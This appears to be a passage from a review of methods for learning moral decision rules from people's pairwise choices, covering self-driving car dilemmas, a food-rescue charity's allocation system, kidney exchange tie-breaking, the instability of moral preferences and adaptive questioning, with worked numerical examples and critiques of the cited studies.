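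Microsoft's Phi-4-mini covered about 23 topics in an average interview, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B covered about 45. Choosing opinions at random covered 33. Most models also tended to choose opinions that human raters had judged well argued, although the models weren't told to consider quality. Two people with identical views could therefore leave very different records depending on which model interviewed them, and views that are hard to express well might come up less often.

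Instructions can correct some of this. When De Lima and Yang told the models that repeated information was less valuable, Qwen2.5 14B's average score for opinions that closely resembled ones the respondent had already confirmed fell from 0.89 to 0.26. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B scored them at 0.96 even with the instruction. The simulated respondent could only confirm an opinion or not, whereas a real one could complain about the repetition or change the subject.

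## Moral rules fitted to people's choices: self-driving cars, food donations and kidney exchange

Answers to moral questions help decide what happens to somebody else, whereas answers about auctions, course schedules and film recommendations mainly affect the people who give them. Three research teams have fitted random utility models to people's moral answers and built decision rules from them. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, considered a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and that will kill someone whatever it does. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, ranked patients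 who need a kidney.

The car and kidney systems remained studies, and Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange. The food system came closer to practice because Lee and colleagues built it into the charity's software, but they tested its decisions only on past donations and described field use as their next step. In a lecture, Procaccia (2026), who worked on both the car and food systems, still used the results of those tests to illustrate the method. The University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects* page describes continuing research on how to scale it. *RescueLens* (2025) describes a different AI tool, which the charity adopted in May 2025 to sort feedback from volunteers.

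| | Self-driving cars | Food donations | Kidney exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,303,778 visitors to a website | 23 donors, recipients, volunteers and staff | 289 online workers |
| Pairwise comparisons | About 14 each | 40 to 50 each, and later 50 to 100 more from some | 28 each |
| Model | Thurstone model for each person | Thurstone model for each person, or a scoring rule they wrote | One Bradley–Terry model for everyone |
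| Aggregation | Average of everyone's weights | Borda count, with more votes for some groups | Pooled answers give each patient a score |
| Test | 3,000 dilemmas | 1,760 past donations | Simulated exchange over five years |

### From 1.3 million voters to one set of weights

The answers about cars come from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors 13 dilemmas in a session. In each one, the visitor chooses which of two groups the car should spare. Noothigattu and colleagues describe an outcome by 23 features, including whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. The utility of outcome x to voter i is a weighted sum of its features, βᵢ · x, and

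P(voter i prefers x to y) = Φ(βᵢ · (x − y))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A car has no time to consult 1.3 million models in an emergency, so the researchers average the weights in advance and the car chooses the outcome with the highest score.

Suppose one voter gives a weight of 1 to each life spared and 0.5 to sparing people who are crossing legally, while another gives weights of 0.2 and 1.5. The average weights are 0.6 and 1. If the car can spare either two people crossing illegally or one crossing legally, the options score 1.2 and 1.6, so it spares the person crossing legally. The first voter prefers to spare the two people by a margin of 0.5, but the second prefers to spare the one by a larger margin of 1.3.

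### When all voting rules agree

Noothigattu and colleagues call this a voting system because the averaged model gives every ranking of the outcomes a probability, which they treat as the share of voters who hold that ranking. Different voting rules often pick different winners, so the researchers looked for a condition under which the rules agree. Option A *swap-dominates* option B if every ranking that places A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped.

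In one of their examples, the electorate divides as follows:

- 35% rank A > B > C
- 35% rank B > A > C
- 10% rank A > C > B
- 10% rank B > C > A
- 10% rank C > A > B

Swapping A and B turns the first ranking into the second and the third into the fourth, and the two rankings in each pair have equal shares. The same swap turns the last ranking into C > B > A, which nobody holds. A therefore swap-dominates B, and similar checks show that both swap-dominate C. A and B tie on first places, with 45% each. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, A's Borda score is 1.35 and B's is 1.25. A also beats B in a direct vote, by 55% to 45%.

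The researchers proved that an option that swap-dominates all others wins or ties for first place under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option lose because some voters ranked it higher. In a Thurstone or Plackett–Luce model with equal noise, an option with a higher average utility always swap-dominates one with a lower average. The car can therefore pick the option with the highest average utility without running an election.

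But this works only because averaging has already removed the disagreements that make voting rules choose different winners. In the earlier example with three chat answers, the majority ranking put A first but Borda count selected B, and neither A nor B swap-dominates the other.

Averaging people's weights can also overturn a majority. When 60% of users favoured one chat answer and 40% favoured another much more strongly, pooling their choices selected the majority's answer, but averaging their weights would select the minority's. Averaging gives more influence to people who answer more consistently, and they may not be the ones who care most.

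To find out how often averaging changes the result, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the car's choices with a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. This is little evidence about real voters, because the individual models produced both results. A typical voter answered 14 questions, and a model with 23 weights can nearly always reproduce 14 answers perfectly. When it can, the plain maximum likelihood method that the paper describes has no finite best estimate, as with the ten diners who all chose tuna.

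The researchers acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few. In their simulations with ten features, the group decision was right 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100. They also cite later work by Kim and colleagues, who assumed that voters' weights come from a common distribution. Each voter's model can then use information from other voters' answers, and this method predicted Moral Machine answers more accurately.

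### A charity's stakeholders vote on each donation

Lee and colleagues worked with far fewer respondents, over a year. Each comparison described two organisations that could receive a donation, using factors such as travel time, neighbourhood poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. After answering, most respondents wrote their own scoring rule. The researchers then showed them this rule and the model learned from their answers, and asked which represented them better.

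Ten of the 15 people who completed the study chose the model fitted to their comparisons over the rules they had written. On 50 new comparisons, the fitted models predicted an average of 83% of answers and the written rules 78%. One respondent kept his written rule, although it predicted 76% of his answers and the fitted model 90%, because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. A member of the charity's staff favoured poorer areas when she wrote rules but shorter journeys when she compared organisations, so how people are asked can affect which values a model learns.

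When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks all the organisations that could take it, and the system combines the rankings by Borda count. Nearly all respondents thought some groups should have more say than others. On average, they proposed giving 46 of 100 votes to the charity's staff, 24 to recipient organisations, 19 to volunteers and 11 to donors. Each group's votes are divided equally among its members, so each of the three staff members has about five times as many votes as each of the eight recipients.

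Suppose the staff rank three pantries A > B > C, recipients and volunteers rank them B > C > A, and donors rank them C > B > A. With two points for a first place and one for a second, A gets 2 × 46 = 92 points, B gets 46 + 2 × 43 + 11 = 143, and C gets 43 + 2 × 11 = 65. B wins although A has the most first places. The software shows a human dispatcher the top 12 organisations and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the final choice.

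When applied to the past donations, the system spread food more evenly than the dispatchers had. The half of organisations that received the least got about 20% of donations instead of 5%. The Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation receives the same amount and 100 when one receives everything, fell from 68 to 42. The median poverty rate of the neighbourhoods served rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median journey fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

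Some of this improvement does not require a moral model. Dispatchers tended to remember organisations they had used recently, and choosing organisations at random lowered the Gini index even further, to 32. The shift toward poorer areas is clearer evidence of the respondents' values, because random choice did not produce it. The simulation applied only some of the constraints that dispatchers face, so real journeys might not be shorter.

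### Breaking ties between kidney patients

In a *kidney exchange*, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them trade donors. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can trade with either of the other two, but not both. The usual algorithm maximises the number of transplants, which is the same either way, so technical details of the software determine which patient is left out.

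Freedman and colleagues used people's judgments to break such ties. Their 289 respondents compared every pair of eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. The 30-year-old who drank rarely and had no other major illness won 94% of comparisons and received a Bradley–Terry score of 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, and a 70-year-old who drank rarely and had no other major illness scored 0.070. The 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission scored 0.003.

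In a second version of the model, each attribute multiplies the score by a fixed factor: about 0.09 for being 70, 0.13 for heavy drinking and 0.29 for skin cancer in remission. Several scores in the paper's table seem to be beside the wrong patients, because the combined scores match the products of these factors only when reordered. With the order corrected, both versions rank the patients identically.

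The algorithm then works in two steps:

1. Count every patient equally and find the largest possible number of transplants.
2. Among the solutions with that number, choose the one whose patients have the highest total score.

The kidney exchange algorithm never reduces the number of transplants on a given day to help a preferred patient. Freedman and colleagues imposed this limit because they had not asked anyone to choose between, say, two patients of one kind and three of another.

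In the simulations, the exchange matched about 62% of patients with or without the scores, but with the scores it matched the most preferred kind of patient nearly twice as often as the least preferred. Almost all of the change affected pairs with a patient of blood type O or a donor of type AB, which are the hardest to match, because the exchange could match most other pairs anyway.

Noothigattu and colleagues object to treating the scores as measures of benefit. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the young patient's score is nine times as high, but this doesn't mean saving that patient is worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues raised the same doubt and tested it by replacing the scores with nearly equal ones, from 1 down to 0.993, that kept the same order. The kidney exchange made almost the same matches.

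The size of the scores can still matter in individual cases. For example, an exchange might be able to save either the most and least preferred patients or two 30-year-olds with skin cancer in remission. The first pair has the higher total under the original scores (1.003 to 0.472), but the second pair does under the nearly equal scores (1.998 to 1.993).

### The case for asking

Organisations already make these trade-offs, often without examining them. Freedman and colleagues describe the weights in many kidney exchanges as opaque and set ad hoc by committees. At 412 Food Rescue, 20% of recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations, although nobody had chosen this as a policy. When staff members saw the models of their own choices, they discovered that some of them favoured mid-sized organisations and others large ones. A fitted model also lets researchers simulate a rule's consequences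 before anyone adopts it, as was done for hard-to-match patients in the kidney study.

The other argument is that people affected by a rule should help make it. The charity's staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short journeys, but some volunteers gave recipients' needs equal weight. Respondents generally thought the resulting system was fairer than one designed by the charity alone. One volunteer lost some trust in the charity after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, though she still thought the system was fair.

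Noothigattu and colleagues add that philosophers have not agreed on principles that a car could follow, so society's view may be the best available approximation. They also cite an argument by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's judgments can cancel out individual mistakes. But this works only if the mistakes differ from person to person, so averaging would not remove a prejudice that most respondents share.

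### Majorities and minorities

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton's *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) questions whether it is fair to combine the moral preferences of people who disagree. Averaging can give a minority less than its proportional share of decisions. Suppose 70% of voters care only about the number of people spared and 30% care only about who is crossing legally, with equally strong weights. The average puts a weight of 0.7 on the number spared and 0.3 on legality. If dilemmas vary evenly in all directions, the minority gets its way in about 26% of the cases where the groups disagree, slightly less than its 30% share of the population.

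The shortfall grows as the groups' weights become more different. If we draw each group's weights as an arrow, the arrows in this example are at right angles. When the angle between them is 150 degrees, the minority wins only about 13% of disputes, and when they point in opposite directions, it never wins.

A chat assistant can avoid this problem by giving different users different answers, but two patients can't both receive the same kidney. One remedy is to change the voting weights, as Lee and colleagues did, but somebody must then decide which groups deserve more votes. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest replacing the single average with a few models that represent different parts of the population. That would preserve the disagreement, but their theorem would no longer apply, so the choice of voting rule would matter again. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*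 (2020) also addresses differences between respondents.

### Who answers, and about what

The website visitors and online workers had no particular connection to the people their answers could affect. Even Lee and colleagues did not ask the people who eat the donated food. They explain that these clients usually don't know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at recipient organisations represented them. All but one of the study's participants were white. The researchers planned to include clients and more people from minorities in later work.

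Freedman and colleagues agree that a real kidney exchange should consult patients, donors and surgeons, but they note that medical training doesn't obviously help anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

People with a stake in the outcome may also have a reason to answer dishonestly. Lee and colleagues think dishonest answers are unlikely to succeed, because each model influences many unpredictable decisions. This is a good argument when someone wants one particular donation, but it is weaker when someone biases their answers consistently. The manager of a large pantry, for example, could exaggerate the importance of size and gain a little from every vote.

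Careless answers are another concern. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out across voters, but a model of one person's preferences is still unreliable if that person changes their answers to the same question. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) found that people did this when asked about kidney patients.

Whoever designs the questions also limits what respondents can express. Moral Machine describes victims by gender and profession, which many people would consider irrelevant to who should live, but leaves out the probability and severity of injuries. Freedman and colleagues tried to reduce their own influence by first asking 100 people which attributes a kidney policy should and shouldn't consider. Eighty said it should consider age, but the survey had mentioned age as an example. The researchers kept the three most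 popular categories and dropped the fourth, whether the patient has dependents. They also represented health by skin cancer in remission, without telling respondents the prognosis.

Leaving out an attribute such as race prevents a model from using it directly, though Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that subtler bias can remain. Lee and colleagues left out organisations' addresses and types for a similar reason. Leaving out other details loses useful knowledge. In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge argues on behalf of a food rescue platform that local knowledge should stay central to such decisions. A staff member at 412 Food Rescue gave the example of an organisation that loves peaches because it makes peach pies. Knowledge like this is one reason to let a dispatcher overrule the software.

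### When the situation changes the weights

People judge simplified cases in these surveys, but the system may act in a situation they never considered. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a robot in a burning hospital that can save either insulin that many patients may need or an unconscious patient. The robot combines the scores from several ethical theories, weighting each theory by its share of public support. Szabo and Modgil argue that the robot should give less weight to a theory it can't apply reliably, for example because it has no time to predict distant consequences.

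They proved that such adjustments can violate the *weak Pareto principle*, which requires that if every theory rates one action above another, the combined ranking does too. Suppose 60% of people support act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and 40% support a version that normally follows rules. The first theory gives the left room 1 and the right room 0, and the second gives them 4 and 3. Both prefer the left room, and so does the weighted average:

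left = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2

right = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2

Now suppose the robot treats act utilitarianism as unreliable for the right room only, and multiplies its weight there by 0.1. After rescaling, act utilitarianism has a weight of 0.13 for that room and the other theory has 0.87, so the room's score becomes 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. The robot goes right, although the left room scores higher under both theories.

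A weighted average that uses the same weights for every action can't violate the principle in this way. Szabo and Modgil nevertheless treat the result as evidence against ignoring context. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which, for example, women can have a higher admission rate than men in every university department but a lower rate overall, because more of them apply to departments that reject most applicants.

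In this example, the right room's score rose only because a theory under which it scored low now counts for less. Adding 10 to both of act utilitarianism's scores doesn't change how that theory ranks the rooms, but the left room then wins by 8.2 to about 3.9. The robot's choice therefore depends on where each theory's zero is set, which is a matter of convention. If one estimate seems unreliable, the robot could instead revise that estimate and keep the theories' weights the same for both rooms.

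### Popular rules and right ones

Even a perfect record of public opinion would not show that the public is right. Boerstler and colleagues cite Rogowski and John, who doubt that aggregating preferences about healthcare leads to equitable results. All three teams accept limits on what a vote can decide. Noothigattu and colleagues would apply the law first and use the vote only if the law leaves the car with a choice, and they hope to add ethical principles over time. Lee and colleagues suggest restricting input to views that people can justify by widely shared principles. Freedman and colleagues would use only attributes that most people consider relevant.

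These limits can exclude some bad rules, but the last of them itself depends on popular opinion. Most respondents who mentioned habits such as drinking thought a kidney policy should consider them, and in the fitted model heavy drinking cuts a patient's score by about 87%. A transplant committee could learn from this what the public might accept, but it would still have to decide whether a patient's past drinking is a good reason to give the kidney to someone else.

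## Unstable answers to moral questions, and what they do to adaptive questioning

The respondents in the kidney exchange study compared each pair of patients once, so nobody knows whether they would have chosen the same patient a week later. Boerstler and colleagues tested whether such choices are stable by asking people the same questions repeatedly. They recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. They could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their attributes so that participants would be less likely to recognise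 a repeated pair.

In one of these pairs, patient A would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependents and had waited five years for a kidney. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one elderly dependent and had waited seven years, but would be able to work 30 hours a week after the transplant instead of 10. Patient A received 63% of the choices.

*Response stability* is the share of times a respondent gives their most frequent answer to a repeated question. Someone who chooses the same patient in 16 of 20 showings has a stability of 80%. The lowest possible stability is 50%, but a person who tossed a coin every time would score about 59% on average over 20 showings, because one side usually comes up more often by luck.

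In the second study, average stability was 99% or higher for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86–88% for the three that divided people. Only one pair in the first study really divided participants, and its average stability was 90%. According to the paper's abstract, participants changed their answers to controversial pairs 10–18% of the time, but the averages for these four pairs imply 10–14%. Only 5 of the 52 people analysed in the second study gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. The analysis covers only participants who gave at least 300 answers (19 in the first study and 52 in the second), and those who dropped out may have been less consistent.

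### Carelessness or close calls

Careless clicking doesn't explain the reversals. In the second study, participants were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. For one pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average to give the unusual answer, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual one. The number of differences between the patients isn't a good explanation either. One of the uncontroversial pairs differed in all five attributes, just like the controversial ones, and its stability was still 99%.

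People changed their answers most when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's answers and calculated the gap between the two patients' scores in each pair. For the controversial pairs, stability rose with the gap (rank correlation 0.54). The method itself produces part of this correlation, because the answers to the repeated pairs were also used to fit the model. If a participant kept switching between two patients, the model would give those patients closer scores.

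Keswani, Cousins and colleagues avoided this problem in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) by estimating the scores only from pairs that were not repeated. They too found that people changed their answers more often on close calls. Their study was much larger, with 1,410 participants, of whom 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. The patients had eight attributes, including past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. In the easiest repeated pairs, seven attributes favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and in the hardest, four favoured each. Participants departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair.

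### Fixed weights with noise, or weights that move

A random utility model expects some reversals. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a respondent who chooses one patient 86% of the time has a score difference of

log(0.86 / 0.14) = 1.8

while 99% corresponds to a difference of 4.6. On this reading, the reversals are useful, because they show how close the choice was. Boerstler and colleagues worry that a model has to learn from difficult pairs to find the point at which a respondent's choice tips from one patient to the other, and that these are the pairs with the least stable answers. But if the respondent's utilities are fixed, the difficult pairs are still the best ones to ask about, because close choices carry more Fisher information. One answer to a pair at 86% is worth about 12 answers to a pair at 99%.

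The worry is more justified if the utilities themselves change. A participant might care most about waiting time on Monday and about dependents on Thursday. Then there is no single set of weights to find, and a model fitted to both days' answers may not describe the participant's preferences on either day.

To look for such shifts, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs in the second study. Models from two sessions with the same participant agreed on about 80% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different participants. The researchers also created artificial participants who always followed a strict set of rules. Models fitted to their sessions agreed on 89% of pairs instead of 100%, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model exactly.

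Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. The gap is weak evidence for this, because the artificial participants never made a mistake. A person with fixed weights and noisy answers would also fall below 89%.

The timing of the sessions is a better test of whether people's weights change. If the weights are fixed and people only add noise to them, sessions a week apart should agree as well as sessions two days apart. In the 2025 study, Keswani and colleagues found that agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, which suggests that some people's weights changed. But the correlation was only −0.12, so time explains very little of the variation in agreement.

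The researchers then split the participants at the median on two measures: how stable their answers were, and how closely the models of their consecutive sessions agreed. On this split, 147 people were stable on both measures, 153 were unstable on both and 104 were stable on only one. Because the split is at the median, about half the sample counts as unstable on each measure, however consistent people are.

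People with stable answers relied increasingly on a single attribute. Those with unstable answers but stable models used many attributes throughout. People whose answers and models were both unstable kept changing how much weight they gave each attribute. For this last group, the paper reports a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the size of the shift in weights, but it measures the shift as a running total, which can only rise.

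Unstable respondents were also harder to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network on each person's answers, using the Bradley–Terry model. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The difference was 5 points with GPT-2, an older language model trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 predicted every group less accurately than the personal models did.

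Some of this extra error is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual answer 15% of the time, even a perfect model of that person will be wrong 15% of the time. But this noise doesn't explain why predictions got worse over time. According to the paper's regression, a model trained on an unstable person's first session had an error rate of about 24% on the next questions and 31% after 240 more. For stable people, the error rate rose from about 14% to 17%.

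### Which changes a system should follow

If someone's moral preferences change, a system could follow the earlier ones, the later ones or some mixture. Keswani and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on why the person changed. The participants who came to rely on one attribute may have been working out their views as they answered, as people often do with an unfamiliar problem, in which case their later answers would be the better guide. Or they may have tired of weighing eight attributes in 60 pairs and taken a shortcut, in which case their earlier answers would be better.

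A third possibility is that these participants became more consistent. Noise in early answers makes irrelevant attributes seem to matter a little, so a fitted model can become simpler even when the person's weights haven't changed.

Participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each attribute had influenced them. Those with stable answers reported being influenced by more attributes than their choices seemed to depend on. They may have used a shortcut that ignored some attributes they still thought mattered, or they may have been wrong about what influenced them, as people often are.

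*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) cites psychological research in which people rely on obvious cues, such as how fluent a text is, when they judge quickly, but can also consider consequences and long-term goals when they reflect. This is a reason to prefer a person's later answers if they have thought about the question in the meantime. Participants in the kidney studies received no new information between sessions and weren't asked to reconsider, so their later answers were not necessarily more considered.

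Some unstable answers may not express a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that a person who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. But they point out that a random utility model can't distinguish this person from someone who has no opinion, or from someone reacting to the wording or order of the options. In a public dataset of ratings for chat assistants, they found 44 cases in which a person gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 of these involved content that nobody could be expected to have a stable view on. For example, one person rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

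Leaving out inconsistent people can change the results. In a second dataset, on how harmful various requests are, less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of the requests. Their explanation is that inconsistent answers lean towards permissiveness. But careless scores near the middle of the scale would have a similar effect if most of the requests were harmful.

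Boerstler and colleagues consider a respondent who is truly indifferent between two patients. This person can choose differently each time and still follow a consistent policy. But the choice matters to the patients, so a hospital that uses the model needs to know when the model's answer is effectively a coin toss. The hospital can't tell if the model reports only which patient scored higher.

Each kind of change has a technical remedy. A developer can give recent answers more weight if respondents are still forming their views, or use training methods that tolerate errors if the changes are noise. Respondents who keep contradicting themselves could be shown the contradictions and asked to resolve them. But the developer must first know which kind of change has occurred, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone rarely reveal this. They recommend also collecting people's reasons,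 as was done in the interview study *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025).

### Simulated changes of mind

A change of mind causes extra trouble for adaptive questioning, because the old answers affect which questions come next as well as the fitted model. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, studied this with simulated respondents, most of whom scored each alternative by a weighted sum of its attributes. They compared three ways of choosing up to 50 pairwise comparisons:

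- Random questioning picks any pair.
- The *version-space* method picks the pair whose scores are closest under the current model.
- The Bayesian method picks the pair with the highest expected information gain.

In each case, the researchers fitted a linear model to the answers and tested it on 1,000 new pairs, averaging the results over 50 simulated respondents. When respondents had stable preferences, made no errors and used a weighted sum, both adaptive methods beat random questioning in every test. They then broke these assumptions one at a time.

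| What goes wrong | Adaptive questioning still ahead | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent switches to using only their most important attribute | Five attributes, switch after 10 questions: Bayesian method ahead again within about 10 more | Ten attributes, switch after 20 or 30 questions: both methods level with random or worse for the rest of the 50 |
| Respondent follows if–then rules | Many attributes: Bayesian method slightly ahead after 30 questions | Few attributes: both methods level with random or worse |
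| One attribute's importance depends on another | Few such interactions | Many interactions |
| Respondent uses attributes the model lacks | Few missing | Many missing |
| Random error in each comparison | Bayesian method, even with large errors | Version-space method, with large errors |
| Weights vary randomly from question to question | Only with small variation | Nearly all levels tested |

The size of a change matters as well as its timing. When respondents narrowed their attention to their four most important attributes instead of just one, both adaptive methods recovered well and stayed ahead of random questioning. Both did worst when respondents switched to a completely new set of weights. After that switch, both methods matched random questioning or fell behind it with ten attributes, but with five attributes the Bayesian method was ahead again within 20 questions.

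These simulations may be harsher than real life because each simulated respondent changed abruptly, whereas the kidney participants seem to have shifted gradually. They may also be milder, since each respondent changed only once. The fitted model weighted answers from before and after the change equally, so discounting old answers, which the researchers suggest, might restore some of the advantage.

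In the last two rows of the table, which correspond to the two readings of unstable answers, adaptive questioning appears to cope with noise but not with moving weights. The comparison is not quite fair, because the same noise setting creates a larger disturbance when the weights move. Attributes ran from 1 to 10, and random variation in a weight is multiplied by the difference between the two alternatives on that attribute. For a typical random pair, the resulting disturbance is about four times as large as the random error in the other test.

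Another, more basic reason for the difference is that comparing alternatives that are far apart makes answers more reliable only if the error has a fixed size. When the weights vary, the error grows with the distance between the alternatives.

When errors were random, with a noise setting of 2, the Bayesian method was ahead of random questioning from about the 20th question. With five to ten attributes, this setting would reverse roughly 8–12% of answers to random pairs, which is similar to the instability in the kidney studies. If the reversals in those studies were mostly noise, adaptive questioning should still need fewer questions than random questioning.

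### Adaptive questions and real answers

A mistaken model can mislead an adaptive method even when the respondent's answers are stable. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that expected information gain then favours questions that are informative only if the model is right. It proposes choosing questions that would still be informative if the model were wrong in the most damaging way, within set limits.

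Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, observed the effect in real answers to an international survey of values on subjects such as family, politics and religion. Their model treats each person as one of 2,058 profiles, and a language model estimates how someone with each profile would answer. They used the model to predict a person's answers to five survey questions from that person's answers to others. They measured its performance by log loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the person's actual answer.

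| Questions asked | Adaptive | Fixed list chosen in advance | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.019 | 1.039 | 1.033 |
| 10 | 1.006 | 1.020 | 1.022 |
| 15 | 1.001 | 0.991 | 1.015 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 1.010 |

Adaptive questioning was best after five and ten questions, but the fixed list had overtaken it by 15. When Wang and colleagues generated the answers from the model itself, adaptive questioning stayed ahead until every question had been asked. They conclude that with real people it narrows its focus too early. The first few answers point to a group of profiles, and the next questions are chosen to distinguish between those profiles, so they may never reveal that the person belongs in a different group. A fixed list continues to cover other subjects. The differences are small, though. At 20 questions, the fixed list gave the true answers only about 2% more probability than adaptive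 questioning did.

These answers came from an existing survey, so the people never faced questions chosen for them. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested adaptive questions on live respondents, about which COVID-19 patients should get a critical care bed when there are too few. They generated 25 policies that rank patients by age and waiting time, and used British data from spring and summer 2020 to estimate each policy's outcomes. Respondents compared policies by these outcomes, including the years of life saved and, for each of six age groups, the chances of getting a bed and of surviving.

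Their method keeps every set of weights that is consistent with a respondent's answers so far, with some allowance for error, rather than trying to learn the exact weights. It then recommends the policy with the highest worst-case value across those sets. Suppose two sets of weights remain. Policy X is worth 0.7 under the first and 0.3 under the second, while Y is worth 0.5 and 0.45. The method recommends Y because its lowest value, 0.45, is higher than X's, 0.3. The method also chooses the question that would most improve this guaranteed value, assuming the least helpful reply possible. The researchers computed the best next question in advance for all 29,523 possible sequences of up to nine replies, so respondents never had to wait.

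The researchers recruited 250 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 193, about half of whom said they worked in healthcare. Each person answered a set of ten adaptive questions and a set of ten random ones. The order of the two sets was randomised, and three unrelated puzzles separated them. The system then recommended one policy based on each set of answers, and the respondent chose between the two policies without knowing which set had produced each.

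Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 (61%) chose the policy based on adaptive questions and 61 chose the one based on random questions. The other 38 were indifferent, in some cases because the two policies were identical. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. The guaranteed value of the recommendation was also higher with adaptive questions (0.60) than with random ones (0.52). This is weaker evidence, because the method is designed to maximise that number and the calculation assumes that the method's model is correct.

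This study is the best evidence that adaptive questioning can help with a moral decision made by real people. Its result agrees with that of Wang and colleagues, who also found an advantage after ten questions. The method's allowance for error may have helped too. The study didn't test longer questionnaires, in which the advantage might disappear, or compare the method with a well-chosen fixed list of questions.

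Johnston and colleagues also report that 128 of the 193 respondents gave a sequence of adaptive answers that nobody else gave, and infer that people's preferences were diverse. Unstable answers would produce much the same result. If two people had identical preferences and each gave their usual answer 90% of the time, they would match on all ten questions only 14% of the time. Respondents also made the final choice between the two policies only once. Random reversals in that choice would have pushed the result towards an even split, so the true advantage of the adaptive questions may be larger than it appears. But everyone answered in one sitting, so the study can't show how many would have chosen the same policy a week later.

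## What a forced choice between two options leaves out

Respondents in the kidney studies mostly judge one case at a time, but some of what people want from an allocation rule concerns all its decisions together. For example, a respondent may want poor patients to receive a fair share of kidneys, which can't be judged from a single pair of patients. Flanigan and Si studied what a system learns about such preferences when it relies on pairwise comparisons. They also considered respondents who can't decide between two alternatives but have to choose one.

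### Several priorities in one person

In their model, a respondent judges a whole *decision rule*, which specifies what to do in every possible case. The respondent holds several *priorities*, such as saving as many people as possible, protecting family members or sharing benefits equally. Each priority j gives every rule F a utility u_j(F) and has a weight ω_j for its importance. The weights sum to 1, and the total value of a rule is

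U(F) = ω₁u₁(F) + … + ω_m u_m(F)

A rule's *regret* is the best rule's total value minus its own. Flanigan and Si use regret to measure a learner's mistakes, but they don't claim that people always prefer the rule with the highest total, because some conflicts between priorities may have no resolution.

A pairwise comparison concerns only one case, but to answer it, the respondent has to compare two rules that differ in that case and agree everywhere else. A priority may favour one rule or the other depending on what happens in the other cases, which the question doesn't mention. Flanigan and Si assume that the respondent considers every way the rule could treat those cases and summarises the differences in one number, such as their average. The respondent then adds up the weighted evidence for each alternative separately to get two totals, s⁺ and s⁻.

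Keeping two totals allows for two kinds of indecision. The respondent is *indifferent* if both totals are small, and *conflicted* if both are large and nearly equal, as when a runaway trolley will kill either the respondent's mother or 1,000 strangers. Suppose a respondent is indifferent when the totals sum to less than 0.25, and otherwise conflicted when they differ by less than a quarter of their sum. Totals of 0.45 and 0.40 then produce conflict, because they differ by 0.05, which is less than the 0.21 needed for a decision. Totals of 0.06 and 0.01 produce indifference. A Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, which is 0.05 in both cases, so it predicts the same choice probabilities whether the respondent is conflicted or indifferent.
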